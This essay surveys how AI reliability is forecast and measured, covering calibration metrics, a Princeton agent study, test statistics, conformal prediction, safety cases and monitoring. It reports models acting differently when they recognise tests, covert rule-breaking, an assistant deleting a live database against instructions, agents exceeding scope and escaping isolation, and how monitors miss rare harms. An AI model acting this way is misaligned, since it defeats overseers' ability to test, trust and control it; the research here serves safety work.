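The evidence behind such forecasts is weaker than their precise dates suggest. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones and became an audit of the available data. Benchmarks had been revised, and testers had changed their procedures. Few records included both a model's scores and the resources used to train it, and many results came from a small number of sources. A trend line fitted to such data may partly reflect changes in the tests.

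It is hardest to predict which new ability a given improvement will bring. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning well. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels, and Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

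Developers can therefore forecast loss well from resources, and broad averages fairly well for about a year, as long as their methods stay the same. They can forecast scores on some benchmarks if they first check that the task follows a trend. They cannot yet reliably predict when a particular ability will appear.

### From abilities to failures

A forecast that the next model will score 95% on a benchmark implies that it will get 5% of the questions wrong. The forecast can't be used to tell which questions those will be, or whether the wrong answers will be harmless slips or dangerous advice. If the test resembles the model's later use, the forecast is still a reasonable guide to how common failures of competence will be.

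Failures of aim need to be measured separately from ability. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing complex work but fell short on staying within its permitted scope. A correct forecast of the improvement would have given little reason to expect the problem. Developers could plot failure rates against loss or computation, as they do with scores, but they have few points to plot. AISI's simulated attacks, for example, give rates for only three OpenAI models, and those rates could fit a straight line or a steep curve, or result from a flaw in the tests.

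Small models may also show no sign of the failures of large ones, since Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities can appear as abruptly as useful ones. Pachocki expects current methods for checking models' aims to become less effective, and models to become more aware of being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, and so will any forecast based on that rate.

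Pachocki proposes limits that do not depend on knowing which ability comes next. Developers would agree not to train models past a certain loss until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour reached a stated milestone. The main difficulty is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's own reservations, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. A limit on loss alone, set just below GPT-4's level, would have done little to slow the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements.

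## Knowing in advance which cases a system will get wrong

People who check a model's work need to know which answers are wrong, and a forecast of its average score doesn't identify them. If a hospital could predict which scans its X-ray program would mislabel, a radiologist could read only those. Otherwise the radiologist has to read every scan or let some errors through.

### Calibration, discrimination and consistency

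Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, reports 70% confidence on every one and succeeds on 70. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence is the same for every task, so a user cannot tell from it which 30 will fail. Identifying those tasks requires discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank cases that will succeed above cases that will fail.

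Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, score both properties from 0 to 1. For calibration, they group the tasks by stated confidence:

calibration = 1 − Σ_*b* (*n_b*/*N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

*N* is the number of tasks, *n_b* is the number in group *b*, *c̄_b* is the average confidence in that group and *ȳ_b* is the share that succeeded. For discrimination, they compare every success with every failure:

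discrimination = (pairs where the success had higher confidence) / (all pairs)

An agent whose confidence is random or always the same scores 0.5 if ties count as half. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both properties. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence on a task and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table compares two imaginary agents that each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks.

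| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on its successes, 30% on its failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The second agent is less well calibrated, since everything it rated at 95% succeeded and everything it rated at 30% failed. It is still far more useful, because its user can find every failure by checking the answers it rated at 30%. A user could also correct its calibration by reading "95%" as certain success and "30%" as certain failure, while no such correction would help with the first agent.

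Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it (*p* = 1), 0.36 if the agent completes it four times in five (*p* = 0.8), and 0 if the agent completes it half the time (*p* = 0.5). A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, so the measure describes repeatability, not quality. Unlike error-incoherence, it does not depend on the size of the total error.

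Two agents with 60% accuracy can have very different consistency. One might succeed every time on the same 60 tasks out of 100, for a consistency score of 1. Another might have a 60% chance of success on each task, for a score of 0.04. After trying each task once with both agents, a user knows which tasks to give the first agent in future but has learned little about how the second will do on any particular task.

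### Overconfident classifiers

Engineers could study the confidence of image classifiers long before that of chatbots, because a classifier gives a probability for each label. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were overconfident. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 16.5 percentage points on average. A much smaller network of a 1998 design was well calibrated. Training explains part of the difference. Once a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 100%. It then gives similarly high probabilities to the labels it chooses for new pictures, including the wrong ones.

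Guo and colleagues recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score *z* for every label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p_i* = e^(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_*j* e^(*z_j*/*T*)

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. Guo and colleagues instead chose the value that gave the lowest loss on labelled pictures they had kept out of training. If the scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 94% when *T* is 1 and 74% when *T* is 2. For the 110-layer network, this correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 points to about 1.3. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Discrimination hardly improves, because a higher temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

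Classifiers have since become less overconfident. Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the newest and most accurate designs were also among the best calibrated, and that increasing a network's size harmed calibration less than it had in older designs. However, a temperature chosen to adjust confidence on pictures from one source may not suit pictures from another. An attacker can also make a classifier's confidence misleading, as with the altered handwritten digits.

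OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely after pre-training, but much less closely after post-training. An agent's chance of success is harder still to estimate, because no single probability in the model corresponds to the success of a job with hundreds of steps. Rabanser and colleagues point out that users of commercial models usually can't see the internal probabilities, so they have to ask the agent how confident it is.

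### Whether people can spot the errors

People often decide what to check by judging which questions look hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this approach in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave 32 models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families five kinds of task: sums, anagrams, questions about places, science questions and reformatting information. For each kind, they measured how hard people would find the task, using features such as the number of digits to carry in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They used 15 wordings for each kind of task and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. An avoidant answer might be "I don't know" or a reply that changes the subject.

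The models generally succeeded less often on tasks that people find harder, so human expectations were somewhat useful for predicting errors. But larger models and those with more post-training improved mainly on hard tasks and kept making mistakes on easy ones. The researchers found no range of easy tasks where either the models made no errors or people reliably noticed them. Post-training also tended to replace avoidant answers with wrong ones. For several of the later models, more than 60% of the answers that weren't correct were wrong rather than avoidant. People who judged the answers accepted wrong ones as correct roughly 10% to 40% of the time.

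In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on the models. The later models were more accurate overall, despite the word "unreliable" in the title. But Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, stressed that they gave plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding questions. A person who receives "I don't know" at least knows to look elsewhere.

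GPT-4 was the most capable model in the experiment. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of the same problems in four newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Even these newer models date from 2024.

Evidence from more recent models is indirect and mixed. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that human effort was still only a rough guide in 2025 to what a model would get wrong. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), all five models got nearly all the multiple-choice questions right, and their errors were concentrated in questions about combining probabilities and questions on which the science is still changing. A teacher could use that pattern to decide which answers to check. But models from different families made identical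 errors on the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have exposed those errors.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

Human difficulty is a crude guide partly because it reduces everything about a question to one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales. Each scale measures how much of one thing the question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although they require the same skill. The researchers also record how hard the answer is to guess.

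One example is a well-known psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had a language model rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on several scales. They then tested 15 language models on the questions and used the results to estimate each model's abilities on the same scales. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. Comparing demands with abilities also gives a reason for the failure, which a score such as "79.8% on a mathematics test" does not.

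The best predictions came from a separate program, called an assessor, trained to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's ratings. It did better than assessors that worked from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model gets 80% of questions right, someone who predicts success every time will also be right 80% of the time.

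The method may also help people predict where a new model will make errors. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length gained most in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* gives working out what a user is actually asking as an example of social understanding. A buyer choosing between a large model and a smaller one that reasons for longer could therefore expect different mistakes from each.

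An assessor needs only the question, so it can give a warning before the system starts work. However, its test used benchmark questions with known answers. An agent's task is harder to rate beforehand because some of its demands appear only during the work, such as when a web page fails to load or a customer changes their mind.

### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys,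 so the researchers used the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. A language model checked the records for rule violations, such as giving a customer access to an account without verifying their identity.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table averages them for the six most accurate agents and for the other nine.

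| Measure | Six most accurate agents | Other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Discrimination | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The more accurate agents were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they were only slightly better at telling their successes from their failures. The most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time but scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, so its stated confidence would have been almost no help in finding the 20% of cases where it failed.

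With five attempts per task, an outcome consistency of 0.79 means that two attempts at the same task end differently about 13% of the time. For the less accurate agents, this happens about 19% of the time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

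Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose only a little. Newer models were generally better at discrimination on τ-bench, but on GAIA discrimination stagnated or got worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because τ-bench has a narrower range of actions and because an agent may be able to tell from the simulated customer's replies whether it has succeeded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

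A single run can mislead. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several made no mistakes on the runs they completed but failed completely on another. Someone who tried such a model once, on a good run, would have ranked it among the best.

Calibration may have improved partly because accuracy rose. An agent that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.37 for calibration at 16.7% accuracy and 1 at 80% accuracy, although it has learned nothing about its own errors. The least accurate of the 15 agents had 16.7% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.36. Developers may also have trained newer models to be less overconfident, as Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

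The comparison between accuracy and consistency has a similar weakness. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so a weak agent can start with a high consistency score and have little room to improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0 through 50% to 100%, its consistency on that task falls before it recovers. Slow progress in consistency is therefore partly to be expected while agents are improving. This does not explain the weak discrimination, which is the more worrying result for anyone who has to find the errors.

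The study has also needed corrections. Four readers noticed that the formula for outcome consistency in an early draft gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, which made agents look much less consistent than they were. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or on public websites, and blocked those routes before publishing the final results. The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them with just 26 tasks, which is a small sample of what agents do. Its newest models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

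### Sensitivity to wording

Repeating a task in the same words can't reveal errors that depend on how the user phrases it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books the right flight when asked for "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". Most of the agents they tested coped well when tools failed, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the tasks were reworded. The effect was usually small on τ-bench. Different wordings still lead to the same few possible actions in a customer-service system, whereas a slightly different reading of a question can start a different search on the open web.

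*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on simple instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". A language model wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts from an existing benchmark. Three variants only changed the wording, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail, such as the number of words. A model passed a case only if it followed the original prompt and all nine variants.

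GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the cases, so in about one case in six it followed the original and failed at least one variant. Changes of wording alone had a smaller effect: GPT-5 followed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 61.6% to 27.9% over the full set of ten. Rankings also changed, with a version of Gemma 3 rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on the stricter test.

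Any model will score lower if it has to pass ten versions of a test instead of one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain cases. Someone who tries several wordings of a request therefore learns something about how the model will handle the next wording.

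Jo and Wilson (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why ordinary benchmarks miss this. They write a model's score on question *i* as:

*φ_i* = *θ_i* + *s*(*x_i*) + *ε_i*

Here *θ_i* is the model's ability on the question, *s*(*x_i*) is the shift caused by the particular wording *x_i*, and *ε_i* is random noise. Averaging many attempts at the same wording removes the noise but not the shift. The shift averages out only over the many ways people would naturally ask the question, and benchmarks usually include just one. A model can therefore give the same answer to a test question every time and still give an unexpected answer to a customer who words it differently.

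### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

An objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve anyway as systems become more capable, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. The Princeton results partly support this objection, because the more accurate agents were better calibrated and broke fewer rules.

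Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to persist for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They also argue that agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. In their data, for example, two agents with accuracies close to 50% scored 0.55 and 0.67 for outcome consistency, and two with accuracies of 79% and 80% scored 0.66 and 0.54 for discrimination.

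Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors a system makes but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to find. Finding them matters even when accuracy is very high. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds and gets 99% right. If it is always less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, staff can find all 100 errors by checking the 100 refunds with the lowest confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, checking 1,000 refunds will find about 10 errors.

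Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable where its actions take effect immediately. The kind of confidence they measured has limited value in the second case, because the agents reported it only after finishing, when a real refund would already have gone out.

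## Preventing errors in systems already in use

When engineers put a narrow system into use, they usually justify it by its test results. The justification has four premises:

1. Testers can tell a right result from a wrong one.
2. They know the conditions in which people will use the system.
3. They draw their tests from those conditions.
4. The system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

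If all four conditions hold, the failure rate in use should be close to the rate in testing. A classifier that sorts parts on a factory line nearly meets all four. The camera and lighting stay the same, an inspector can check any label, the test pictures come from the same line, and the program cannot distinguish test pictures from others.

A change in the conditions of use can make a system's test results worthless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability is specific to the environment in which it runs. The same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate one rate from the other.

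### How much a clean record shows

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* tests, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

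Aviation has a much stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years will fly about ten million hours. If any of 100 faults could destroy an aircraft, each must occur no more than once per billion hours on average to keep the expected number of disasters over the fleet's life to about one. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming such a rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Littlewood and Strigini note that the official requirement leaves out software faults.

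Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes one exception to this, a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. Image classifiers partly qualify, since a computer can run a million pictures through one quickly. However, someone also has to work out the right answer to each test, which often takes longer than running it.

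Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. In one set of records analysed by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because testing exposes the most frequent faults first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's clean record isn't enough to show that the new one is reliable. This is a serious limitation for a language model that its developer replaces every few months.

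### Tools for narrow systems

Engineers can also reduce the harm from errors that testing has not removed. The simplest method is abstention, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using labelled examples that they kept out of training. Suppose a classifier makes 130 errors on 1,000 pictures. With a threshold of 90%, it might label 700 pictures, 14 of them wrongly, and pass the other 300 to a person. A higher threshold would let fewer errors through but give the person more work. Abstention depends on the classifier being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and an attacker can often prevent this.

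Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, replaces a system's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For an image classifier, engineers take 99 labelled pictures that were not used to train the classifier and give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label. They sort the scores from low to high. If the 90th score is 0.8, the system will output every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a new picture with probabilities of 55% for "fox", 40% for "dog" and 5% for "cat", it outputs "fox or dog".

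The guarantee follows from counting. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the set includes the right label. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the sets will be larger. But 90% is an average over all pictures, so the sets might include the right label for every cat and dog and for only 70% of foxes. The guarantee does not hold if the new pictures come from a different source.

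Randomised smoothing protects against small deliberate changes to a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the picture, add random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and output the most common label. A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. They prove that the label stays the same for any change smaller than

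*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common label, *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, *R* is 0.64. If they are 99% and 1%, *R* is 1.16. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from the copies, and the result holds with a high level of confidence that the engineers choose.

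The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. The last column is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly with a guarantee that no change to the picture up to that size would alter the label.

| Size of change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correct, with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Stronger noise protects against larger changes but lowers ordinary accuracy. The changes covered by the guarantee are also smaller than their stated sizes may suggest. Shifting every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by only 1/255 already produces a change of size 1.5 or so. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that guarantee a stable label under larger changes or changes of other shapes, as well as several proofs of the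 method's limits. The method guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong.

### Restricting the conditions of use

If engineers can't make a system reliable everywhere, they can limit it to the conditions in which they have tested it. Makers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. The domain may include only certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather, and the car has to stop safely or not start the trip if it would otherwise go outside these limits. This brings the premises that the operating conditions are known and that the tests match them closer to the truth, even on public roads.

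Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did this analysis itself, and the results are little evidence of how the cars would perform on snowy roads in Minnesota.

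The cars had also driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths. About 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2023. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better than that average. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rates can be compared much sooner. New software complicates both comparisons, because an earlier version's miles are only indirect evidence about the next one.

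### The same premises for a general system

All four premises are weaker for a general system. Testers can often tell whether a program runs, but not whether an investment memo is right, since two competent analysts might disagree about it. To test an agent, they would also need a list of side effects to rule out, which users seldom write.

Yampolskiy and Fox warn in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that advanced systems may meet situations that were not used to program, train or test them. They were writing about future systems that match or exceed human abilities, but users already bring chatbots problems that the developers never considered. The conditions of use also change after testing. Rabanser and colleagues mention databases that move, data formats that change and tools that get updated, and recommend repeating the tests periodically to check whether an agent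 has become less reliable.

A developer could build tests from real use by sampling its customers' requests, if privacy rules allow. The sample would reflect past use, and customers may have avoided tasks the system did poorly. Agents are harder to test this way because replaying a request to cancel a booking, for example, requires a copy of the booking system. The trials are also not always independent. AISI's agents, for instance, reused material that earlier agents had left behind.

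Some of the tools for narrow systems also work less well on general ones. Conformal prediction can score each of three labels, but it can't list every memo a model might write. Randomised smoothing relies on slight noise leaving a picture's meaning unchanged, whereas a small edit to an instruction, such as changing "do" to "don't", can reverse it. Abstention carries over best, since a model can reply "I don't know", but an agent needs to estimate its chance of success before it acts.

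### Models that recognise tests

Even a narrow program can behave differently in a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and the cars used their full pollution controls only during those tests. Engineers had written the software to do this, but language models can recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

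In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. They used the answers to calculate the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more like a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored from 76% to 89%. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored highest in their family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

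Li and colleagues measured an ability that a model may not use unless asked. Their scores are also valid only if the models answered honestly. The choice of records affected the results too, because every model tended to judge sessions produced by Claude models as more like real use than sessions produced by GPT or Gemini models. A ranking of models could therefore change with the mixture of records.

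In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported evidence that models act on this ability. They tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if they treated the situation as a test and more often if they did not. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

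Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found a pattern in each one's internal calculations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers did. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the aims of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

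If a model recognises when it is being tested, the 3/*n* rule becomes unreliable, and more tests of the same kind don't fix this. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 80% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 tests are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't make this correction unless they know which tests the model recognised. If it recognised all of them, the results put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

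One way to make tests more realistic is to take real conversations, remove the model's last reply, and have a new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. These tests are probably still more realistic than benchmarks. The method suits chatbots better than agents, because agents need an environment to act in.

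### What developers do instead

Developers can't show that a general system's failure rate is acceptable everywhere, so they combine several partial safeguards. Many set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability (in hacking, for instance) that require stronger protection before release. Breaking into a well-defended network during a test is good evidence that a model can hack, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may not have found the right instructions or the model may have held back. Thresholds also concern what a model can do rather than how reliably it behaves, so a model well below them may still delete a customer's files.

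Another safeguard is staged release, in which a small group uses the system before everyone else. This gives the developer evidence from real use, which no benchmark can provide, and limits the damage from failures in the meantime. Suppose early users complete 100,000 tasks without a serious failure. The 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 0.003%, if the tasks are independent and someone would have noticed a failure. If the public then gives the system 100 million tasks a day, there could still be up to 3,000 serious failures daily. Early users may also be more careful than later ones and less likely to misuse the system.

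Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from an isolated trial into ordinary use, with higher minimums for agents that act without human review. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well the other 99% of the time. They also warn that developers could train for such scores without fixing the underlying faults, or treat a good score as enough reason to release an agent.

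Limiting an AI system's permissions reduces the damage its errors can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Instructions are text that the model processes, and it may fail to follow them. Permissions are enforced outside the model, so if the assistant's account can only read the database, a command to delete it will fail.

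Engineers can have strong evidence that a permission will be enforced, because the program that enforces it is ordinary software with a short specification. They can test it without predicting what the model will do. But permitted actions can still do harm. An assistant with read-only access may put private records in a reply. The software around the check may also contain a fault, and a capable agent may find it. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but they reached Hugging Face. Yampolskiy and Fox regard such confinement as a stopgap, not a guarantee, at least for systems more intelligent than people.

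Monitoring means that a person or another program watches what the system does and can stop it. Its records are direct evidence of behaviour in use, so they help people find failures nobody predicted. But they cover only what the monitor can recognise, and rare failures are hard to pick out. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. People who check the alarms may start to dismiss them. A monitor also has to act before a harmful action takes effect, so it must be very fast or delay the work.

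### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them to help decide whether to release a system. In a safety case for a coding agent, the developer might claim that the agent will not destroy a customer's data. That claim could rest on five others: that the agent can't reach the live data, that it can't obtain a password that would give it access, that a monitor would stop an attempt, that backups exist, and that staff can restore the data from them.

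The format helps critics find the weakest point in an argument. It also shows where safeguards support each other; for example, working backups protect the data even if the monitor fails. Confidence drops quickly when an argument needs all of its claims to be true. If five independent claims are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 77%. Li and colleagues add that if a case relies on tests that models easily recognise, it must allow for the models behaving differently in use. They recommend reporting how recognisable each test was alongside its results.

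A good record is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer with ten safe releases could therefore claim about 92% for the next, and even that assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones. They found that adding a long failure-free test to such a record helped, but not dramatically. They concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate ultra-high dependability for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later international safety standard recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult demonstrating this is. A safety case for a general system can therefore support a modest claim about a limited use much better than a claim that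 serious failure is almost impossible.

### Adding a second system

Redundancy is a common remedy for unreliable parts. If each of two pumps fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in a million. A developer might similarly have two AI models do the same job and act only when they agree.

Multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often both systems fail if the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of inputs and each fail on 1% of the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, like the pumps. Even if their failures on the hard inputs are unrelated, both programs fail on one input in 100,000, ten times as often as multiplying their overall rates suggests. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams do fail together more often than unrelated failures would, and Butler and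 Finelli argue that no practical experiment could establish independence at the failure rates aviation requires. Language models are likely to be worse, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. When they do, the mistake gets through and their agreement makes it look confirmed.

Agents add two further difficulties. Comparing results works only before anything irreversible happens, so the developer would have to compare proposed actions instead of finished work. Two good agents may also take the same steps in a different order, so a disagreement over the next command does not mean that either is wrong. If the system stops at every disagreement, it will rarely finish a long task.

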